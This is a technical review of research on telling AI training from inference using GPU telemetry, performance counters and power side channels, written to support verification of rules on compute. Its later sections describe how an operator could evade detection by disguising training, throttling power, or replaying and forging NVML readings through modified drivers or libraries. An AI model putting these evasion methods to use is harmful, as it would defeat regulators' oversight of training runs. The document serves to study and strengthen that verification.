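# Inferring AI workload type and model architecture from accelerator telemetry and side channels

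## What a chip emits when it trains or serves a model

An AI accelerator is a chip for neural network arithmetic. Most of the research on this subject studies graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. A neural network is a chain of layers, most of which multiply their inputs by a large table of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. Inference, or serving, uses the finished weights to produce an output, such as the next word of a reply. Both run on the same chips and consist mainly of the same matrix multiplications, but they load the chip's arithmetic units, memory and network links in a different order and rhythm, so power draw, temperature, memory use and timing also differ.

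Some traces of a chip's activity are telemetry, which means readings from the chip's own sensors. Others are side channels, which are unintended traces of the computation, such as the current in a power cable or the magnetic field around it. Researchers try to use either kind to infer what type of job is running and, in some cases, the model's architecture.

Much of the recent interest comes from proposals to regulate AI through computing power. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to verify rules on large training runs. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification for international agreements, and Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that would monitor training above certain compute thresholds, and restrict or prohibit it, while allowing inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point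 out that such schemes assume a regulator can know when training occurs. In the United States, from October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Self-reporting depends on developers being honest. If they aren't, enforcing a rule that covers training and exempts inference requires a way to tell the two apart from outside.

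### One training step

A language model trains in steps on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each step, the chips run a forward pass and a backward pass on one batch of text, exchange gradients and apply an optimizer update.

In the forward pass, the network predicts each next token, and a loss function scores how far off the predictions are. A linear layer with input $x$ and weight matrix $W$ needs one matrix multiplication, $y = xW^\top$. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to find the gradients, which measure how the loss $L$ changes with each weight. The same layer now needs two matrix multiplications, $\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}W$ to pass the error signal to the previous layer and $\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right)^\top x$ to get the gradient for $W$. Both passes are compute-bound, meaning the speed of the arithmetic units limits how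 fast they run. According to *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025), a study of low-precision training, linear layers account for over 90% of the arithmetic in a model with 30 billion parameters.

*A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for six language models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters on a server with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The forward pass took 29–34% of a training step and the backward pass 58–65%, close to the one-to-two ratio expected from the number of multiplications. The weight update and synchronisation between chips took the remaining 3–11%. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that power recordings show a short stretch of high power for the forward pass and a longer, more variable one for the backward pass.

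Large models train on many chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the weights and works on its own share of the batch, so the chips must add up their gradients before updating the weights. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the payload as the number of parameters times the bytes per value, or 16 GB per step for eight billion parameters in 16-bit numbers. Other arrangements split the network itself across chips and send intermediate results between them. During either kind of communication, the network links limit the speed of the job, and the chips' power falls if they have nothing else to compute. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply that absorbs such swings, gives a near-instantaneous drop of 80% for an NVIDIA H100. In its example, a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing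 and 7 MW while communicating.

The dip is sometimes shallower. Braga and colleagues note that a GPU with work loaded but stalled, waiting on another chip, uses nearly as much energy as a busy one. Operators also have reason to fill in the dip, since power swings on this scale can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small filler program that draws up to 800 W and completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale training cluster. So a flat power trace can come from a training run, even one that nobody is trying to hide.

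The last phase is the optimizer update, which changes the weights. AdamW, a standard optimizer, keeps two running averages, called moments, for every weight. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) counts sixteen bytes of memory traffic per parameter, because the gradient, both moments and the weight are each written once and read once at two bytes. The update needs only roughly a dozen arithmetic operations per parameter, so memory bandwidth limits its speed and the arithmetic units are idle for most of it.

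For Llama-3.1-8B, the update moves about 128 GB. On an NVIDIA H200, this would take about 50 ms of a 134 ms step, at the speed Kukreja and colleagues measured for a well-optimised AdamW (61% of a ceiling of 4,252 GB per second). But their batch was a single sequence of 512 tokens. A larger batch lengthens the forward and backward passes but not the update, which is one reason the update can take a much smaller share of the step in other measurements.

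Inference has no update phase, so the update is the most useful landmark for recognising training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current into one H200 ten million times a second and found that the update made training stand out more than any other phase did. In their hardest disguised runs, it appeared as a brief, deep dip in power. They expect that memory bandwidth explains the dip but did not measure this, though the byte count above supports their explanation.

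A separate update phase is a scheduling choice, however, that training does not require. *GreedySnake* (2025), a system for training with weights on solid-state drives, describes a pipelined variant in which each layer's update directly follows that layer's backward pass. Gradient clipping, a common practice that keeps training stable by limiting the overall size of the gradients, conflicts with this because it needs all the gradients before the first update. FORGE aims to go further and combine the update with the calculation that produces the gradient. Anyone who adopted it for efficiency would also make the update phase harder to identify in telemetry.

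Wang and colleagues saw a slower cycle spanning many steps. The run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state on disk. During each save, computation largely pauses and power drops to near that of an idle GPU.

Their traces come from fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. Three variants of training recur in the studies of hidden work. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the optimizer step takes far less computation. Gradient accumulation runs the forward and backward passes on several small micro-batches and sums their gradients before applying a single update, so updates are less frequent.

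### One inference request

A model answers a prompt in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, using large matrix-by-matrix multiplications. In the second, decode, it generates the reply one token at a time. Each new token requires a pass through the whole network, using matrix-by-vector multiplications. For each token, the chip also has to fetch the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token and grows as the reply does.

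The roofline model makes the difference exact. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as a ceiling on throughput,

$$\min(P_{\text{peak}},\; B \cdot I),$$

where $P_{\text{peak}}$ is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, $B$ its memory bandwidth and $I$ the arithmetic intensity, meaning the operations done per byte fetched. The two limits cross at $I = P_{\text{peak}}/B$. On the laptop GPU in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of small devices, the crossing lies at about 79 operations per byte, and decode falls an order of magnitude below it. Decode is thus memory-bound, and prefill compute-bound. In one decode test with 32 requests at a time, *HAWK* (2026), a paper on serving models across mixed hardware, reports that the GPU's matrix units were only 35% utilised in one main operation and 22% in another.

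The optimizer update performs less than one operation per byte, so it is strongly memory-bound, like decode. Training and inference therefore both alternate between compute-bound and memory-bound work, and a detector can't tell them apart just by looking for one or the other.

Power level does not reliably distinguish prefill from decode either. *AIMeter* (2025) records prefill peaking nearly 90 W above decode for Llama2-7b on one NVIDIA A800, and Wang and colleagues also found higher power in prefill on data-centre GPUs. On the two small devices in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, average power was about the same in both phases, because moving data to and from memory uses a large part of the power budget. *HAWK* likewise found that GPU power did not closely follow computational efficiency from one phase to the other. The power gap between the phases seems to depend on the hardware and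 on whether one compares peaks or averages.

Rahman and Tajdari put more weight on energy. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so they argue that training should use three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens, however the workload is disguised. This holds for the arithmetic, but a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens were processed. In the serving runs of Wang and colleagues, going from 1 to 256 simultaneous requests cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72, far more than the factor of three. They also found that in both training and serving, heavier load raises power only until the GPU reaches its limit, after which the extra work takes longer, so a busy inference server can draw as much power as a training job.

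A training run repeats the same step for hours or weeks, at roughly one cycle a second in large synchronous runs, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They argue that inference has no such fixed rhythm, since a server adds and drops requests at every decode step. However, their power traces are simulated, and the absence of a rhythm is built into the model that generates them. Wang and colleagues found that measured serving power does repeat when the number of requests in flight is constant and the replies finish together, with a period close to the average time per request. Real traffic is less orderly, but a regular rhythm alone does not prove that a chip is training.

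### Who takes the reading

The available signals differ in speed and detail, but who handles the readings matters more to a verifier, an outside party who does not rely on the operator's claims.

The easiest signals to collect come from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the standard software interface to a GPU's built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of its readings, which cover compute utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic each way over PCIe, the link to the host computer. Polling them does not measurably slow the job. Polling faster helps only up to a point, because the power value refreshes at its own rate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that each refresh takes tens of milliseconds or more, depending on the GPU, so a 50 ms optimizer update can fall between two readings. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents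 an external power meter, reports that the built-in sensors typically return averages, though NVIDIA added instantaneous readings in a May 2023 driver update.

Performance counters are hardware tallies of lower-level events. NVIDIA documents a lightweight set, suited to continuous monitoring, that covers compute-unit activity, memory activity, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink (the fast link between GPUs). These counters are averaged over an interval and do not identify individual GPU programs, known as kernels. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) describes a similar set available through NVML. Some tools do profile individual kernels, but Rahman and Tajdari report that one such method adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, which makes it too slow for permanent monitoring. Both NVML readings and counters reach the verifier through software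 on the operator's machine, so an operator might falsify them.

A program that shares the chip with another job can get a signal about that job without access to the sensors, by timing its own small operations. These slow down when the other job is occupying the memory or the arithmetic units. Monfared and colleagues studied timing and memory signals in 2026 for the case in which neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy.

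Analogue measurements bypass the machine's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, which picks up the changing magnetic field around a conductor, onto the GPU's auxiliary power cables. The coil responds to frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz and does not register steady current, so it shows how the current varies but not the absolute power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same model of probe at a lower sampling rate. Other researchers have placed magnetic sensors near the cables. A meter can also sit on the input to a rack or a whole facility, where it is easier to retrofit and guard. However, it measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips, and the power supplies between the meter and the chips can smooth the signal.

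| Signal | Who takes the reading | Typical rate | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML telemetry | operator's software | 1 per second | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Built-in power sensor, fastest useful polling | operator's software | about 50 per second (V100), 10 per second (A100) | *Part-time Power Measurements* |
| Light performance counters | operator's software | at most 10 per second | Wassermann and colleagues |
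| Timing on a shared chip | the program sharing the chip | no fixed rate; one reading per timed operation | |
| Rack or facility power | verifier's meter | about 10 per second | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Supply current of one GPU | verifier's probe | 199,808 per second | Kimpson |
| Supply current of one GPU | verifier's probe | 10 million per second | Gargiulo and Kulp |

The fast probes provide only one channel, while NVML provides nine. They also require someone to get physical access to the hardware and keep the probe secure afterwards.

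### Two questions and two adversaries

Researchers use these signals to try to infer the type of workload and the structure of the network. The workload may be training, serving, or something unrelated to AI, such as rendering or mining cryptocurrency. The structure consists of the network's layers, their order and their sizes. Researchers can in principle recover it because a layer's type and dimensions determine how long it runs and how heavily it uses the chip, so a detailed enough trace shows the layers in sequence. Henrique Maia and colleagues recovered network structure in 2022 from the magnetic field of GPU power cables.

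In most of the literature, the person inferring a model's architecture is an attacker trying to learn a design that its owner wants to keep private. Workload type is more often inferred by a verifier or a cloud provider, and the party running the job is the one with something to hide.

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor, or the hardware. A tenant might disguise training as inference, or split a run across several cloud providers so that each part stays under a reporting threshold. Ordinary telemetry is a reasonable source of evidence about a tenant because the provider collects it from beneath the tenant's software.

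A hardware operator owns or runs the whole machine, so it can reschedule any job and controls the software that returns the telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold for this adversary only if the chips prevent it from disabling the polling, altering the values or feeding in synthetic ones. Kimpson assumes an operator that has the same control over the GPU's software but cannot touch the probe. The measurements then depend on the security of a sensor on a cable rather than on the chip's firmware, and the operator can still change what the chip computes.

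## Telling training from inference with the GPU's built-in counters

If the readings can be trusted, NVML is the obvious place for a verifier to start, because every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation supplies them. To test how much can be inferred from the readings, Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models and recorded the nine readings once a second. They used the recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to decide whether a GPU is training a neural network.

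The GPU models span four generations of NVIDIA hardware and range in memory from 6 GB (the RTX 4050, a laptop chip) to 192 GB (the B200). Some jobs did not run on every GPU because they needed more memory than some of the GPUs have.

Training accounts for 867 of the runs. Of these, 180 are ordinary jobs such as training an image classifier or fine-tuning the language model BERT. Another 72 use data parallelism, 152 split the weights of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters across several GPUs, and 42 use LoRA. The other 421 are disguised training, which Rahman and Tajdari altered to look like inference or something unrelated to AI. Another 352 runs are inference, 264 of them with language models. The remaining 185 are neither, and are mostly scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle GPUs.

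The experiments took about 65 hours of wall-clock time, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. Recordings this short may miss infrequent events such as checkpoints.

### Why a threshold is not enough

A simpler detector, with no learned component, would place each job on the roofline model and flag any whose arithmetic intensity falls in the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari tested this on one GPU model, the H100 NVL, and found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations (35.3%) fell inside the training range.

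Prefill resembled training most clearly, with almost exactly the same intensity in 32-bit arithmetic. Image classifiers moved into training's range as they processed more images at a time, and vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were already there with a single image. Decode, by contrast, was memory-bound. Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, changed a job's intensity without changing its purpose.

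The 35.3% doesn't estimate how much real inference such a rule would flag by mistake, because Rahman and Tajdari chose corner-case configurations and drew the training range from runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the bytes per number doubles the operations per byte, so training in 16-bit arithmetic would occupy a different range and the percentage would probably change. Training and inference would still overlap, because training includes a forward pass and prefill is a forward pass. NVML also doesn't measure operations per byte. Its nearest substitutes are average power and average utilisation.

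Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a detector has to use the way the signals change over time.

### From readings to features

The classifier works on windows of a recording, which in the main results are 30 seconds long and start every 15 seconds. The software reduces each window to 166 numbers, called features.

Most of these (117) are plain statistics. For each of the nine readings, the software computes thirteen of them, including the mean, the standard deviation, the extremes, four percentiles and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier. For readings $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with mean $\bar p$, the usual definition at a delay of $k$ readings is

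$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(p_t-\bar p)(p_{t+k}-\bar p)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-\bar p)^2}.$$

Rahman and Tajdari compute the autocorrelation $r_k$ of utilisation, power and memory use at delays $k$ of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. For example, $r_{10}$ is high for a signal that repeats every ten seconds but not for one that fluctuates at random.

The remaining 34 features include the ratio of power to utilisation, the rate at which memory use rises, the share of time the GPU is idle, and a measure of how strongly the pattern of power use repeats. Rahman and Tajdari meant the last one to detect epochs, or full passes through the training data. Three more features describe how quickly memory use levels off in the first 30 seconds. Rahman and Tajdari added these after one form of disguise, claiming memory in advance, had defeated an earlier classifier.

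One reading a second is too slow to follow training steps shorter than two seconds, because a sampler needs more than two readings per cycle. A faster cycle can still produce a false, slower ripple in the samples, but the classifier cannot be using the order of forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update. It must rely on coarser differences, such as how steady the load is.

### Two decisions

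In the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use, the classifier makes two decisions, each with a random forest. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, here 400. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the mean power is above a certain value, and is trained on a different random sample of the examples. Averaging the trees' outputs gives a probability, and the verifier chooses the threshold for raising a flag. A regulator looking for covert training might set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, whereas a cloud provider that doesn't want to accuse its customers might set it high.

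The first forest classifies the work as machine learning or not. It uses all 166 features and relies heavily on absolute levels, since neural networks tend to fill memory and keep power and utilisation high.

If the first forest identifies a run as machine learning, the second classifies it as training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari trained the second forest only on machine-learning runs. They removed the means, percentiles, minima, maxima and ranges of memory, power and clock speed, which describe absolute levels, so the forest uses the signal's shape, periodicity and autocorrelation instead.

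They give two reasons for dropping the levels. The first is that a forest given the levels can learn facts about particular chips and models, such as "this GPU draws 600 W when it trains", which are useless on another GPU. Autocorrelation avoids this problem because if a bigger chip draws twice the power on the same job, the mean doubles but the factor cancels out of $r_k$. The second is that an operator could otherwise evade detection by throttling a training job to the power level of typical inference.

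Rahman and Tajdari split the decision in two because a single three-way classifier can label a job "other" even when it assigns machine learning a higher total probability. For example, if it gives 33% to training, 32% to inference and 35% to other work, its top answer is "other", although the two machine learning classes add up to 65%.

Rahman and Tajdari credit cumulative energy with helping to catch the disguised workloads that are hardest to detect. But over a fixed window, energy is mean power times the window's length, so it is a level. They do not say whether the second forest keeps energy as a feature.

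### Accuracy on familiar work

Rahman and Tajdari report an accuracy of 98.21% ± 0.84 points, pooled across all nine GPU models, with a recall of 98.90% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. They used 26,496 windows of 30 seconds from the 1,396 runs that produced at least five readings. When the classifier labelled a window as training, it was right 97.39% of the time. This precision depends on the share of windows that were training, which the other rates imply was just over half, so it would be lower in a data centre that mostly serves models.

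The 98.21% accuracy may not describe the two-stage version. Rahman and Tajdari give no separate accuracy for the two forests working in sequence, and the same figure appears in a comparison of learning algorithms that seems to involve a single forest with all 166 features, levels included. In that comparison, XGBoost, another tree-based method, reached 98.14%, while logistic regression, which only takes a weighted sum of the features, reached 89.81%.

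Accuracy was only slightly lower with a 5-second window (98.15%) than with windows of 15 seconds or longer (98.2% to 99.0%), so a verifier could get an answer quickly. The result also weakens the case that the classifier depends on patterns over time. A 5-second window holds about five readings, too few to compute an autocorrelation at a delay of five seconds or more, or to find a slow rhythm. If the classifier does almost as well without these patterns, much of its accuracy on familiar jobs probably comes from simpler statistics, possibly including the levels of the readings.

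The 1,396 runs behind the 98.21% must include nearly all of the 421 disguised ones, so the figure is not strictly the baseline for undisguised work that Rahman and Tajdari present it as. For undisguised work alone, they report 100% on new runs on any of the nine GPUs.

The 100% accuracy on undisguised work is hard to reconcile with the false-positive rate. Only training runs are disguised, so every false positive comes from undisguised inference or other non-training work, which the classifier supposedly always identifies correctly. One possible explanation is that a forest trained on disguised training runs starts to flag some ordinary inference. If so, preparing for evasion increases a verifier's false alarms. The two figures may also count different things, such as whole runs and single windows. Rahman and Tajdari do not explain the discrepancy.

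### New runs, new workloads and new GPUs

How impressive these numbers are depends on what was new to the classifier in each test. Rahman and Tajdari ran three kinds of test, which are easy to confuse.

| New to the classifier | Covered by its training data | Disguised runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run | The workload and the GPU model | Yes | 98.21% |
| The workload | The GPU model | No | 97.6% on average |
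| The GPU model | The other eight GPU models and, probably, many of the same workloads | Apparently not | 100% on eight models; 99.4% or 99.8% on the B200 |

To get the 98.21% figure, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated. They kept all windows from one run in the same group. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so a classifier tested on a window next to one it had learned from would look better than it is. But the same workload can appear in several groups, and recognising a fifth recording of GPT-2 training after learning from four is a modest achievement. That might be enough for a cloud provider whose customers run the same popular software all day.

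Rahman and Tajdari left out one undisguised workload at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The average accuracy was 97.6%, only slightly lower than in the other tests. This test is closer to the problem of a verifier facing an honest operator who runs something new. But they report only the average, and with roughly 90 undisguised workloads, it could mean small errors on many of them or complete failure on about two. The difference matters to a regulator, who would have to investigate an operator every time if its workload always triggered the alarm.

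To test transfer to unfamiliar hardware, they held out each of nine GPU models in turn and trained on the other eight. Accuracy was 100% on every held-out model except the B200, where it was 99.80% according to one table and 99.4% according to the text. They conclude that a regulator could deploy one classifier everywhere, even on GPU models it has never sampled.

That goes further than the test supports. Many workloads ran on more than one GPU model, and Rahman and Tajdari do not say that they removed the test workloads from the other eight GPUs' training data. The classifier may therefore have learned from the same job on a different chip. This would help explain why, on the laptop GPU, a classifier trained on the other eight GPUs reached 100%, while one trained and tested on that chip alone reached 95.14%. More data, probably including the same jobs, seems to help more than training on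 the same chip. The test does show that a known job can be recognized on different hardware, but nobody tested a new job on a new chip.

The hardware was often not very new to the classifier either. The B200 is from the same generation, Blackwell, as two of the desktop GPUs. The two H100 variants and the H200 share a generation, as do the two A100s. The RTX 4050 was the only one for which the classifier had no data from another GPU of the same generation. The classifier's 100% result on it is encouraging, but the RTX 4050 is a laptop chip, and rules on large training runs concern data centres.

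Classifiers are less accurate when they are trained on one GPU model and tested on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data-centre GPUs, but often fell below 50% from consumer to data-centre GPUs, which is worse than guessing on a balanced test. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance, because a regulator would have access to many GPU models. That seems right for today's NVIDIA chips, but a regulator would start with much less data for a chip from a new manufacturer.

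### Older attempts on clusters and laptops

The idea of sorting jobs by their hardware readings came before the interest in detecting hidden training. Operators of shared computing clusters wanted to know what their users were running so they could match jobs to machines. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs and invited others to improve on their results. They used seven readings, covering utilisation, memory, temperature and power, sampled roughly nine times a second over windows of about 60 seconds.

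The challenge's labelled jobs were all AI training, and the task was to decide which of 26 neural networks each job was training. It therefore didn't test whether machine learning can be told from other computing, though Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence for that. The task was closer to recovering an architecture, but only from a fixed list. The best result was 93.02%, from a random forest that used 28 numbers per window, the variances and covariances of the seven readings. So slow, coarse telemetry carries quite a lot of information about which known network is running.

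Tang and colleagues obtained the 93.02% from a minute in the middle of each job. The same method gave 81.80% on the first minute. They suggest that jobs look alike at the start because all of them are loading and preparing data. The 93.02% may also be somewhat too high, because a job on several GPUs produced several recordings with the same label, and they do not say whether they kept all of a job's recordings on the same side of the train-test split. Rahman and Tajdari avoid the same kind of leak within a recording by grouping windows by run.

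Security researchers have used hardware counters to detect cryptocurrency miners that criminals hide on other people's computers. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (HPC stands for hardware performance counters), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 events, such as cache misses and mispredicted branches, on the main processors of two laptops. They compared eleven cryptocurrencies with eleven ordinary tasks, including video calls, games and 3D rendering. A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with at least 99.9% accuracy on both laptops, and five-second samples were enough. It also recognised Bitcoin mining by a program that was not in its training data.

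Mining is easy to detect because a miner runs one fixed algorithm over and over, and no other laptop task closely resembles it. Training a neural network is also repetitive, but inference uses much of the same arithmetic, so the two are harder to tell apart. Gangwal and colleagues found that a mining profile from one processor worked on another machine with the same processor but was useless on a different processor. Rahman and Tajdari saw similar failures when they trained on a single consumer GPU, which suggests that their pooled classifier was portable because it was trained on varied hardware.

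Gangwal and colleagues left GPUs to later work. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) studied them using readings from an NVIDIA tool built on NVML. The experiment was small. It used one consumer GPU and compared three configurations of a common mining program with a 3D rendering program, a GPU stress test and a video game.

### What finer counters add

Performance counters can reveal more about a job than NVML can, but collecting them is more intrusive. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the Nsight Compute profiler inserts its own libraries into the running program, intercepts the program's communication with the GPU driver and gathers the requested counts each time the program launches a kernel.

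In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used this profiler to check models while protecting the privacy of the computation. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the method identifies types of inference with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters per kernel. They put its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

The method's code, in sept-usc's *Wave* repository, instead checks an operator's claim about the size of a model. For example, a cloud provider may promise to answer requests with a model of at least a certain size. The number of operations and bytes that a matrix multiplication needs depends on the number and width of the model's layers, so the counters constrain the model's size. The software looks for a model below the promised minimum that would fit the counts, and if it finds one, the promise is in doubt. A similar check covers a promised maximum, including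 cases where the operator splits large matrix operations into small ones to hide the model's size. sept-usc report testing the code on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100.

Wave and the NVML classifier are therefore hard to compare by accuracy, because they have different purposes. Slowly sampled readings can suggest that a GPU is training, while per-kernel counters can test a specific claim about the model it is serving. The overhead of per-kernel counters would limit their use to occasional spot checks on an operator who agrees to them.

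### Where the classifier has not been tried

Rahman and Tajdari worked on single machines with at most eight GPUs. Their largest models had 70 billion parameters for training and 671 billion for inference, and frontier models are often much larger. They expect training across many machines to remain distinctive because of the communication it requires, which is plausible, but they have no recordings of such training. All their GPUs are NVIDIA models released since 2020. AI chips from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon have their own telemetry, so a classifier for them would need new data. The results are also weaker for disguised training.

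If the features that describe the first 30 seconds are measured from the start of a job, a verifier who begins watching partway through could not use them.

The most serious gap is probably that Rahman and Tajdari did not record an inference server handling requests from many users at once, which is how a company serves a popular model. The GPU in such a server may be busy all day and draw as much power as in training, so features such as the idle fraction would also separate serving from training less well. The recordings also leave out data processing pipelines and predictive analytics. The 3.06% false-positive rate therefore comes from 537 short runs of Rahman and Tajdari's own inference and other work, and it could be higher or lower on a commercial service.

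## Whether the operator can falsify the counters

All of these results assume that the readings have not been falsified. The evaders in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments changed what the GPU computed, but not what the software reported. An operator who owns the machine can instead train without disguising the workload and falsify the readings.

### Invented and replayed readings

A sensor on the GPU measures power. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) passes the reading to the driver, which the operating system uses to control the GPU. The NVML library then passes it to the monitoring program, which sends it to the verifier. The operator administers every stage between the firmware and the verifier, so it could modify the driver, replace NVML with a library that returns invented numbers, edit the monitoring program or change the outgoing messages.

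Falsifying the counters doesn't take unusual access. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied the security features of NVIDIA's H100 by adding their own code to the open-source part of the driver and loading modified libraries to observe the closed-source parts. They only wanted to observe the software, but an operator could use the same access to change what it returns.

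Invented readings have to be consistent with each other. For example, temperature follows power with a delay, and a classifier trained on real recordings might flag readings where it doesn't. The operator can avoid this problem by recording a GPU while it serves a model, then sending the verifier that recording while the GPU trains. The operator could also send live readings from a second GPU that is serving a model.

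A better classifier can't solve this, because it sees only the readings. If the operator replays recordings of its own honest inference, then whatever rule the classifier applies,

$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{replay}) = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest inference}).$$

The detection rate equals the false-positive rate, which was about 3% on Rahman and Tajdari's non-training workloads, so any change that raises one raises the other. Adding features or sampling faster doesn't help if the operator can replay the added measurements too.

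In a funding request on Manifund, a grant funding site, Rahman writes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries and in any operating system running alongside the job could let an evader insert false readings. He plans to add external sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors, to a test rig of consumer GPUs.

### The three protections

Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need three protections besides the classifier. They built none of them.

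The monitor first needs a tamper-resistant read path, which takes values from a source the operator can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Without one, later cryptographic steps are useless, because a valid signature on a false reading only proves who signed it.

The second is signed, replay-proof transmission. The chip signs each message with a secret key held in its hardware, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. The operator could still resend old readings with their valid signatures, so the verifier also sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the chip must include in the signed message. The key must also be unique to the chip. Otherwise the operator could substitute signed readings from a GPU that isn't training for those of one that is.

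The third is secure boot of the monitor, in which the machine checks the monitoring software before starting it and the verifier gets proof of which version is running. Rahman and Tajdari want this to cover the classifier's weights and the code that computes its features, since an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference. A verifier who ran the classifier on its own computers would have less to protect but would still depend on the program that collects the readings.

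### What current GPUs provide

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already contain many of the necessary parts. Since the H100 generation, they have offered confidential computing, which is meant to prevent a cloud provider from reading or altering the data of customers who use its machines.

Gu and colleagues describe how an H100 can report what software it is running. A small processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the main control firmware before launching it. NVIDIA also burns a unique identity key into each chip at manufacture, which only one security processor can access. The GPU can then issue an attestation report, a signed account of its software. According to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, the request for a report passes through NVML and the driver, as a request for a power reading does. But the chip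 signs the report, so the operator can't alter it on the way without the verifier noticing.

However, the report covers the GPU's identity and software, not its power or utilisation. NVIDIA describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists results that include the driver version, the version of the firmware that starts the GPU, and whether the report's "measurements" match the reference values. These measurements are fingerprints of software, so a GPU could pass every check while training a forbidden model. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its remote attestation service describes a cloud service that checks this evidence and issues a signed result.

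Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, say that the H100 has no tamper-proof usage log and that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also say that users can control and reset performance counters directly. They propose secure meters that users could not reset, which would count arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent between chips. They say it is still a research question how to adapt existing counters for this purpose.

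Confidential mode partly protects the read path. The GPU and the driver agree on secret keys and encrypt the messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor. Usage readings probably travel over this link, and if so, the host machine could not change them in transit. But the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, which Gu and colleagues note has full privileges over the GPU. Confidential computing protects the customer from the host, but a verifier needs protection from whoever runs the job. If the operator controls both the host and the virtual machine, the encrypted link ends in software that the operator can modify.

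Secure boot of the monitor is the closest to being available. Some processors can isolate a whole virtual machine from its host and attest what it contains. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, developers no longer have to write special software for such machines. Intel offers a service that attests a protected virtual machine together with its NVIDIA GPU, though it relies on NVIDIA's service to attest the GPU. A verifier could use this to confirm that the right monitor had started. The verifier would also have to deny the operator administrator rights inside the virtual machine, or the operator could tamper with the driver that supplies the monitor with data.

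On the eight-GPU machine that Gu and colleagues used, confidential computing worked with only one GPU at a time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an auditor may not learn enough about a job running on many chips from the trusted output of a single chip.

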